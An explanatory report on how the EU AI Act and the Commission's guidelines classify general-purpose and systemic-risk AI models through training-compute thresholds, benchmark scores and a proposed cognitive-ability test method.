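# How AI regulation defines "general" and "capable" models: training compute, benchmark scores and the problem of measurement

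## What the law has to decide and why it uses stand-ins

A general-purpose AI model is a single model that people can use for many different tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT, can draft a contract, translate it, and write the code for a website to host it. Since 2023, governments have been writing special duties for the developers of such models, with heavier duties for the developers of the most capable ones. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed example. Such a law has to define which models count as general and which as highly capable, but researchers have no agreed way to measure either property. Legislators therefore use measurable stand-ins, chiefly the amount of computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

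### From the use of a product to the model itself

European product law usually starts from a product's intended purpose, as did the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Under the proposal, a system for screening job applicants would carry strict obligations and a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). This method works when a company builds a system for one task, because the company knows whom the task affects and which errors matter, and can test for them.

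The same general-purpose model may underlie a recruitment tool, a summariser of medical records and a video game, each made by a different company, and the model's developer may not know about any of them. These companies did not train the model and often cannot inspect its data or methods. If the law places duties only on uses of a model, those duties fall on companies that know little about its faults. Some risks, such as help with a cyberattack, are not part of any declared use.

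Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that raised this gap in the public consultation of August 2021, so he has a stake in the claim that people saw the problem early. But the dates support it. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments sit, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. By late 2022 the Council had agreed to put some obligations on providers of general-purpose systems. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing tiered rules for what it called foundation models, and negotiators merged the two positions that December.

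### Sorting models before attaching duties

A law that places duties on AI models has to define which models it covers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide this decision into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what to require above that value. For example, a law might aim to prevent large-scale harm to society, target advanced general-purpose models, identify them by the computation used in training, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and require reporting and testing above it. The answers constrain one another. A duty to submit a form can apply to many models with little burden, but a duty to run months of safety tests calls for a higher threshold that covers fewer models.

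The AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models (GPAI models) into two tiers, and the duties of the lower tier apply to all of them. Their providers, the companies that put them on the market, must write technical documentation, give downstream developers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

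The upper tier includes all GPAI models with systemic risk, whether or not they are open-source. Their providers must also evaluate the model, deliberately try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a provider's global annual turnover, so a provider has good reason to care how its model is classified.

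### What the definitions leave open

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in point 63 and high-impact capabilities in point 64, and neither definition contains a number. To count as a GPAI model, a model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and its generality must be "significant". High-impact capabilities, which put a model in the upper tier, are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...".

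The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), recruited 15 outside experts to look for a firmer basis for the definitions. The Commission released their six studies on 14 October 2025, two months after the duties began to apply. The editors, David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez, wrote in an opening note that on these issues "a clear scientific consensus has yet to be established".

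The word "significant" presupposes a scale of generality, but the Act offers no way to rank a model that writes in forty languages but cannot add against one that handles mathematics, chemistry and law, but only in English. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), one of the JRC studies, quotes Recital 98, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, which guides interpretation. Under that recital, a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a large body of training data should count as general enough. The parameter count is a stand-in for generality, and the Commission has since adopted a different one, an indicative figure of 10^23 operations in training.

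How many "distinct tasks" a model can do depends on how narrowly one defines a task. Translation from French and from German may count as one task or two, and legal exam questions as one or thirty. Burden and colleagues point out that the choice of unit and the meaning of "wide range" depend on each other, since a short list of broad tasks can lead to the same verdict as a long list of narrow ones. A regulator therefore has to define both together.

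Whether a model performs a task "competently" depends on the standard of comparison. A translation good enough for a tourist may be useless in court, and a model may answer chemistry questions better than most adults but worse than any chemist. Competence also depends on the model's tools, since a model with a calculator or web search can do things that the bare model cannot. The definition covers only the model, but a model cannot take an instruction without software around it, so any test has to assume some surrounding system. The Act does not specify which system to assume, and it does not define "AI model".

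The upper border is hard to fix for a different reason, because "the most advanced" models change every few months. On a strict reading, only the leading model and its equals qualify. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the JRC studies, proposes that regulators look at the top 10 to 20, a policy choice that can hardly be derived from the text. It also says that whether a model stays in the tier depends on the tier's purpose. A model can drop out once newer ones overtake it if the regulator wants early notice of new capabilities, but it has to stay in if the aim is to watch every model above some level of ability, however ordinary that ability becomes. The uncertainty also affects systemic risk, which point 65 defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

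The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation from the European Parliament and Council, amended Article 3 of the Act but left this wording in points 63 and 64 unchanged. It only revised the meaning of "safety component" and added definitions for small and mid-sized companies.

### Proxies, thresholds and the units they come in

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured. A threshold is the value of the proxy at which a duty begins. EU law used proxies and thresholds before it covered AI models. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates. The rule is meant to address a platform's effect on society, but users are easier to count. The General Data Protection Regulation instead requires impact assessments for data processing "on a large scale", without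 giving a figure. Heim and Koessler cite both laws as precedents for using a threshold only to identify what deserves a closer look.

The usual proxy for AI models is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic a computer does to train a model. Training involves running data through the model and adjusting its parameters many times, and each pass takes a great deal of arithmetic. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 2.5 by 4.1, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

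Heim and Koessler give a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at full speed would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in that time. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips in a real training run fall short of their rated speed. A chip's speed is easy to confuse with the total compute used in training. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

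The other common proxy is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 school mathematics problems with one point for each correct answer. A model that solves 400 of them scores 80%. That score directly measures how the model did on those 500 problems. It becomes a proxy when someone takes it as evidence of mathematical ability in general.

### Four demands on a proxy

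A proxy is useful to a regulator only if it tracks the property that matters. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute tracks risk through a series of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each of these correlations is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

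The regulator also needs the measurement before release, and preferably before training, since some duties concern how a company trains and guards a model. User numbers exist only once a product is on the market, and capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because they plan large runs in detail.

If only the developer can produce a figure, the regulator has to trust it. A cloud company that rents out chips can see roughly how much computation a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data, but an outsider who wants to confirm a capability score generally needs access to the model.

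Last, the proxy should be hard for companies to manipulate to stay below the threshold. With a given design and training method, a developer can cut compute only by training a weaker model, which is close to what the regulator would want anyway. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because the developer might lower the model's result on the test the law uses while leaving its abilities almost intact. Better training methods let later models reach the same level with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion.

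No available proxy does well on all four. Capability tests measure something closer to the risk, but compute is easier to count and available sooner. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards a company must adopt. Erben and colleagues and Pistillo and colleagues also defend compute thresholds as the best tool currently available, or one of the best. Lennart Heim co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is weaker support for compute thresholds than agreement among three independent works would be.

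### How compute figures entered law in 2023

Some of the earliest proposals came from industry. In May 2023 OpenAI suggested that oversight of very advanced AI might start at a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Microsoft wrote the same month that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". Pistillo and colleagues, who collect these statements, identify President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 as the first compute threshold in operation. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

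While EU negotiators were discussing tiers of their own, Google's lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued that regulation should reach general-purpose models only where someone deploys them in high-risk applications. It also objected to compute as a measure, because two models may use the same number of FLOP but differ in safety if only one has carefully checked data and continuous safety testing. If there had to be a tier for very capable models, Google wanted performance tests to define it, much as crash tests judge a car by how it behaves in a collision rather than how it was made. The objection to compute is sound, but the paper conceded that such tests were not yet commonly established and proposed leaving them to voluntary codes. Negotiators who accepted the argument would therefore have had no means of measuring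 the property they were regulating, even though it was a better one to regulate than compute.

France and Germany then argued that general-purpose models should not be regulated at all, because they feared handicapping their own companies. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* says the dispute threatened the whole Act. The compromise kept the tiers. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (7 December 2023), which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes an automatic "systemic" label for models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Under *Article 51* of the final EU AI Act, a model above that threshold is instead presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission may also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision.

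### Two ways for a threshold to be wrong

A threshold produces a false positive when it catches a harmless model and a false negative when it misses a dangerous one. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A developer who uses twice that much compute to train on poor data and gets a mediocre model has produced a false positive. Another developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, a technique called distillation, and stays well under the threshold. If that model gives criminals real help in writing malware, it is a false negative. Google's paper warned of false negatives in particular, citing distilled models as one reason.

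Raising the threshold spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs to use a better proxy or assess individual models as well. A false positive burdens a company with paperwork and testing and takes up the regulator's staff time. A false negative may lead to far more damage, at least where the duties that the model escaped would have prevented it.

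Critics have called the EU's figure of 10^25 both too high and too low. In a statement on the political deal of December 2023, Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, called it too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Less than two years later, Erben and colleagues found it too low and recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The threshold had not changed in that time, but training compute had grown. Erben and colleagues report that it grew four- to five-fold a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024, a rate equivalent to 16- to 25-fold over two years.

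## How the EU decides that a model is "general-purpose"

Developers had no final official test for whether their models counted as general-purpose until 18 July 2025, when the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The duties for these models began on 2 August. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission alone enforces these duties and has said it will follow the guidelines.

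### The test step by step

A developer first estimates the model's training compute. If the total exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the developer then checks whether the model can generate language, images from text, or video from text. A model that can do any of these meets the criterion. Language may be written or spoken, and the Commission counts computer code as text. In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model on a broad range of text from the internet. This is likely a GPAI model because it exceeds the compute threshold and can generate language, and its varied training data also suggests wide ability.

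The Commission calls the criterion "indicative", meaning that it shows whether a model is probably general-purpose, but the final test is the definition in Article 3. A model that meets the criterion is therefore not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can handle only a narrow set of tasks, and one that misses it is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

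This qualification is easy to overlook, and the Commission has not always made it clear. Its announcement of 1 August 2025, preserved in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, presents the compute figure and the ability to produce language as the definition itself.

### Exceptions above and below the figure

Nearly all the worked examples in the guidelines concern models that are too narrow to be general-purpose. These hypothetical models are each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. One transcribes speech, another reads text aloud, and another writes songs with lyrics. All three meet the criterion because they generate language, but they are not general-purpose if they can do only that one job competently. The same goes for a sound-effects model that can produce rudimentary speech but can't keep it consistent over a short conversation.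 Models that play chess or simulate the weather do not meet the criterion, because they produce neither language nor pictures from text.

Two of the Commission's examples, a model that sharpens images and one that fills in their damaged parts, fit the criterion badly. The Commission treats both as meeting it because they generate images, but the criterion requires a model to generate images from text, which such models need not do. The slip is probably left over from the consultation draft of April 2025, which covered any model able to generate "text and/or images". It doesn't affect the result, because both models are too narrow to count as general-purpose.

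The guidelines give no example of the opposite exception, a model that counts as general-purpose without meeting the test. The only model they describe below the compute threshold is a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which doesn't qualify because it also can't perform a wide range of tasks. The draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, did include an example. It described a model trained only on speech, which had enough compute but the wrong kind of output under the draft's rule. Benchmarks showed that the model could do about as many things, about as well, as general-purpose text models, so the Commission concluded that it should count as one. The final text classes speech as language, which made the example unnecessary, and the Commission didn't replace it. A developer whose small model does many things well must therefore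 decide without an example what would make it "exceptional".

### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

The figure goes back to Recital 98, with its billion parameters and "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that the model learns from raw data, for example by predicting the next word of a text, without people labelling the answers. The recital does not define a large amount of data. The Commission therefore looked for a number that would cover both size and data, and chose compute because it is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together. For a typical language model, the usual approximation is

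compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one.

To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the compute used to train existing models of about a billion parameters. The April draft used four such models and proposed 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines use eight and raise the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. According to a footnote, academic groups and non-profits had trained some of the draft's models purely for research, so the Commission judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It dropped two, kept two and added six, but does not name any of them.

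| Reference model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | In the draft | In the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 billion | not given | 3 × 10^21 | yes | no |
| Language | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | yes | no |
| Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | yes | yes |
| Image | 1 billion | not given | 1.0–1.2 × 10^23 | yes | yes |
| Language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | no | yes |
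| Language | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | no | yes |
| Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | no | yes |
| Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | no | yes |
| Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | no | yes |
| Language | 1 billion | not given | 6.5 × 10^23 | no | yes |

A model with exactly one billion parameters would, by this formula, need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the new figure of 10^23 FLOP (6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^23). Under the draft's figure, 1.7 trillion would have been enough. Five trillion tokens is a large amount of data by any ordinary meaning of the words, but training a billion-parameter model on that much uses only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

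Recital 98 and the guidelines' compute criterion give conflicting results for a language model on the Commission's own list. The model has 3.8 billion parameters, almost four times the one billion in Recital 98, so it should count as general on the recital's wording. But training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took less than 10^23 floating-point operations, so the criterion suggests that it is not general. The model with 600 million parameters is too small for the recital but exceeds 10^23 because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Neither the recital nor the guidelines are binding, so a court would have to apply Article 3 and consider what these models can do.

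The 10^23 threshold matches the recital's description only as long as developers train small models on about as much data as companies did in mid-2025. The Commission acknowledges this by calling the figure typical "as of the time of writing". The figure measures how much compute companies usually use to train a model of a certain size. According to the recital, such models can perform a wide range of tasks, but the calculation does not test this. When the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, it had changed its sample of models but not its idea of generality.

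The threshold's legal force also changed. The draft guidelines presumed that a text or image model was general-purpose if it was above 10^22 FLOP and that it was not if it was below, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, also describes the draft's rule as a rebuttable presumption. The final version calls the threshold only "indicative", possibly because a presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it, and non-binding guidelines are a weak basis for creating one.

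### Output as a sign of generality

A test based on compute alone would include large models of every kind, even weather simulators, so the criterion also depends on what the model produces. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explained that a model limited to text, audio, images or video could be general if that medium was "flexible enough". The guidelines later turned this idea into a fixed list of output types.

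The argument for language is stronger. The Commission finds that models trained to generate language can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A single text model can summarise a judgment, explain a proof and plan a journey, because people do all of these things in words.

The Commission uses a different argument for image and video models. It concedes that they usually have a narrower range of abilities, but includes them because they can make many kinds of visual output. It relies on Recital 99, which describes large generative models as a typical case because they allow "flexible generation of content", and names text, audio, images and video. But variety of output is a looser standard than variety of tasks. A model that can paint a harbour or a face on request may still be doing one task, illustration.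 By the Commission's reasoning, a music model that can write a lullaby or a march would also be general, and the recital lists audio. Yet the guidelines treat generating music from text prompts as a narrow set of tasks, without explaining why generating pictures from text prompts is different.

Models that write only code are another unsettled case. The draft guidelines used such a model as an example of when a provider could rebut the presumption, on the ground that coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop the example and count code as text, so a code-only model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP meets the criterion. Its provider would have to argue that programming is too narrow to be general, and that argument gets weaker as people do more kinds of work by writing programs.

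The list has its largest effect on models that act or predict without using words. A robot controller that only sends commands to motors does not meet the criterion, however much compute was used to train it. A controller built on a language model meets it if the model can still answer questions. The Commission gives weather models as an example of models that do not meet the criterion. A model that generates protein structures most likely does not meet it either, because it produces neither human language nor images from text, although the guidelines do not cover biology. It is also unclear from the guidelines whether protein and DNA sequences, which are usually written as strings of letters, count as "text".

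The result seems right for most of these models, because they are specialised. But the Act's upper tier contains only *general-purpose* models with systemic risk, so a model that is not general-purpose can't enter it, whatever its training compute. A very large biology model could be dangerous within its specialism, and its provider would still have none of the upper tier's duties to test and secure it. The Act's rules for high-risk uses might apply to a product built on the model, but the European Commission notes that the Act does not cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

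### Objections to the criterion

In the consultation, the Commission asked whether respondents agreed that training compute was the best available metric "despite its various shortcomings". *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response in the German parliament's lobby register, agrees in effect, though reluctantly. It considers tests of a model's abilities the best measure, and warns that a compute threshold covers too many models and misses large performance gains from little compute. But it prefers compute to the other simple measures, because the volume of data doesn't indicate its quality and the amount of money invested is an even less direct measure of ability. It asks for capability tests as an optional alternative, while acknowledging that benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack a standard approach.

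The Commission did not add a formal alternative to compute, though a provider can still argue from a model's abilities under the exceptions. It kept compute for practical reasons. General-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to list their tasks definitively. Many developers, some of them small, have to classify their own models, so they need a cheap check, and compute is fairly easy to estimate. In the draft, the Commission called benchmarks "too immature" for reliable classification, and in the final text it says only that it may take them into account in future. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now.

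Lawyers also raised concerns about legal certainty. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined. A model above the training-compute figure may turn out not to be general-purpose, and one below it may turn out to qualify, so companies still have to assess their models' abilities closely. It adds that the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for new technology. The complaint is fair, but the uncertainty affects developers of specialised models above the figure and versatile small models below it, while developers of large chatbot models have no real doubt about their models' status.

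A more basic objection is that the criterion departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should describe what a technology does without specifying how. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) illustrates the principle with a 2002 EU telecoms directive that defined communications services as those that convey signals over networks. Skype's internet calls fell outside the definition even though they did the same job as telephone calls, and the unequal treatment caused years of complaints until legislators removed the distinction.

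Meyers and colleagues find the Act's definition of a GPAI model largely neutral because it mostly describes abilities. They argue that the parameter count in Recital 98 weakened that neutrality and that the Commission broke with it by adopting a compute figure, though they accept that the industry's demand for measurable thresholds makes this choice understandable. Recital 97 supports their criticism. Under that recital, the definition should be based on "key functional characteristics", and the amount of arithmetic in training is not a function of the model. But the definition should also be clear enough to enable legal certainty, and a purely functional test would provide less of it.

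They expect the figure to do harm in practice, because companies and regulators will focus on counting operations instead of asking whether a model is general, and some companies may game the count. Developers can also combine several small, specialised models into a system with general-purpose abilities. This is a serious problem for the first tier, because the generality then lies in the combination, and perhaps no single model in it reaches 10^23 FLOP. Many of their other examples, such as distilled models that may inherit the dangers of a larger one, are more relevant to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, where the Act itself creates a presumption. At 10^23, the exceptions at least let a provider or the Commission consider what the model can do.

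The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published the paper with support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. The paper states that these members bear no responsibility for its content, but both companies have an interest in where the thresholds are set. It recommends that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models, reconsider the role of compute in both tiers.

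The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, but it had not revised them by late August 2026, when its publication page still offered the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, also gives 10^23 as the current figure, though it dates the guidelines to 2026 rather than 2025.

### What a first-tier provider has to do

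When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that at least 201 models had reached the compute figure and another 126 might have. The count came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and does not show how many of the models are on the EU market.

The first tier of duties, set out in Article 53, mainly concerns information. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model, without waiting to be asked, covering the model's intended tasks, its limits and how to integrate it. The provider must have a copyright policy that includes up-to-date technical means of recognising when rights holders have reserved their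 works. It must also publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on provider duties only if the modification is large.

According to the European Commission, open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative only if they meet three conditions. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, the provider must not monetise it, and the model's parameters, architecture and usage information must be public.

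Providers in this tier do not have to test whether their models are dangerous, so a rough proxy does less harm here than in the upper tier. If the proxy misses a general-purpose model, the main effect is that product makers and rights holders get less information.

The Commission expects developers to estimate before a large training run whether their model will pass 10^23 FLOP. Providers whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce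 the duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

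## Measuring generality with cognitive tests

The Commission infers generality from training compute and the type of output. The alternative is to test what a model can do. The most developed proposal for this is the JRC study by Burden and colleagues, published three months after the Commission settled on 10^23 FLOP. The study has no legal force, but it turns the Act's definition into four practical questions: which abilities to test, how to test them, how well a model has to do, and how to combine the results into a single judgment.

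### From fourteen abilities to four

The study tests abilities from psychology that many tasks share, rather than listing tasks. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of many intelligence tests, arranges human abilities in three layers: general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

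The link to AI is not new. *AI Evaluation* (2014) noted that the theory's broad abilities roughly match the subfields in an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception. In 2021 a team that included two of the JRC authors, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, expanded on the theory to produce 14 abilities relevant to machines:

- memory
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
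- attention and search
- planning and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- modelling other minds
- metacognition, or judging one's own knowledge

Burden and colleagues want to spare developers a long series of tests, so they keep only four of the 14 abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They consider these the minimum for a general-purpose model but accept that a different selection may be defensible. Leaving out sensorimotor interaction is easy to justify, since a model can do most office work without a body, but planning is harder to leave out now that companies use models as agents for long tasks. Factual knowledge is not among the 14, although a model that reasons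 well can do fewer distinct tasks if it knows no law or medicine.

The tests have to suit the model's medium, so a speech model gets spoken questions, and competence in one medium is enough. Models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks are excluded before testing. This requirement, which is based on how people can use a model, would exclude a weather simulator, as does the Commission's list of output types.

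### How ADeLe scores an ability

The study recommends ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) for the tests, a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). All four JRC authors also worked on ADeLe, so their recommendation is not independent.

The method first grades each question on 18 scales, of which 11 cover cognitive abilities, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A rubric for each scale describes the levels from 0 to "5+", with three sample questions per level. For example, in one classic psychology question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may demand level 4 in modelling other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

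Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a common answer for each. Across the different scales, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the agreed ones ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This suggests that people and the model apply the rubrics in much the same way, though both sets of ratings could be wrong about what makes a question hard for a machine.

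Next, the model under test answers the questions. To score its logical reasoning at level 3, ADeLe takes the questions that demand level 3 reasoning and discards any that demand more than level 3 of something else. It leaves out a legal puzzle that needs level 5 knowledge, for example, because a wrong answer might be due to ignorance of the law. The testers then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, which usually fall as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

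Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions on natural science right, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is its ability. The percentage depends on the mix of questions. If the testers repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. This helps a regulator, who could replace questions that have leaked into training data without moving the threshold.

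The 50% rule comes from psychological testing and fits the word "competently" less well, because a model with an ability of 4 fails half the questions at level 4. Two models with the same score can differ in reliability, since one may answer nearly everything correctly up to level 3 while the other makes mistakes at every level. A regulator who cares about dependable performance could require 80% success at a lower level.

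### What a level means in human terms

ADeLe's levels have no everyday meaning, so Burden and colleagues propose to calibrate them on people. About 1 person in 10^*l* would succeed at a task of level *l*, so one person in ten could do a level 1 task and one in 1,000 could do a level 3 task. They prefer this to comparing a model with the average human score on a benchmark, because an average hides how much people vary. If everyone scores close to 50%, a model that scores 40% is worse than nearly all of them, but if human scores range evenly from 0 to 100%, the same model beats about two people in five.

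Testers cannot measure the high levels directly. If *n* randomly chosen people try a question at level *l*, about *n*/10^*l* of them will succeed, so a level 5 question would need 100,000 people for one expected correct answer. The study suggests that dozens of people per question are enough for levels 1 and 2. But at level 2, fifty people would give only 0.5 correct answers per question on average, so testers would have to pool many questions of the same level.

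For the higher levels, the study proposes either extending the curve from measurements in the middle of the scale or recruiting people likely to succeed. Extending the curve assumes that it keeps its shape where there are no data. Recruiting experts can confirm that somebody can solve a question, but not how rare such people are. The choice of population matters at every level, because a chemistry problem that 999 in 1,000 adults cannot solve may be routine for chemists.

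Burden and colleagues have not done this calibration, and their results use ADeLe's original levels. They try out thresholds between 3 and 4 for general-purpose status and describe 3.0 as "intermediate". On the proposed human scale, a threshold of 4 would require a model to succeed half the time at tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, which is far more than "competently" suggests. Either the calibrated levels would differ greatly from the current ones, or these thresholds are too strict for the Act's definition. Either way, a regulator who adopted a threshold now would have to reset it after the calibration.

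### Combining the scores

The study considers several ways to turn a model's domain scores into a verdict. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number, so a high score can make up for a low one. The geometric mean takes the nth root of the product of n scores, and the harmonic mean averages the scores' reciprocals and inverts the result. Both penalise uneven scores, the harmonic mean more heavily. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5.

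A regulator can also set a pass mark for each domain and count the passes. The study first gives two passes as an example threshold and later suggests three out of four, because even the best models have occasional blind spots.

Burden and colleagues applied the three means to 15 language models. The table shows 11 of them, with the resulting verdicts at two thresholds.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | At 3.5 | At 4.0 |
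|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | general | general |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | general | general |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | general | general |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | general | general |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | general | not general |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | general | not general |
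| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | general | not general |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | general | not general |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | not general | not general |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | not general | not general |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | not general | not general |

At a threshold of 4.0, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters counts as general-purpose, but GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B do not, even though the Llama model is almost thirty times as large. At 3.5, all three qualify. GPT-4o falls short of 4.0 on all three means in Burden and colleagues' table, yet they give it as an example when they write that the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose seem to qualify at 4.0.

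The small model's lead probably comes from the choice of domains. DeepSeek distilled it from R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Zhou and colleagues found that such training improves logical and quantitative reasoning even in small models, while scores on the knowledge scales depend mainly on model size. The JRC's four domains test reasoning but not knowledge, so the larger models' greater knowledge doesn't raise their scores.

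The choice of threshold affects which models count as general-purpose far more than the choice of formula does. Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 cuts the number of general-purpose models from eight to four, and at 4.5 only o1 remains. The study tried 17 thresholds between 1 and 5, and its table shows that all three formulas classify every model the same way at each threshold. Burden and colleagues therefore consider the arithmetic mean, the simplest of the three, a reasonable choice.

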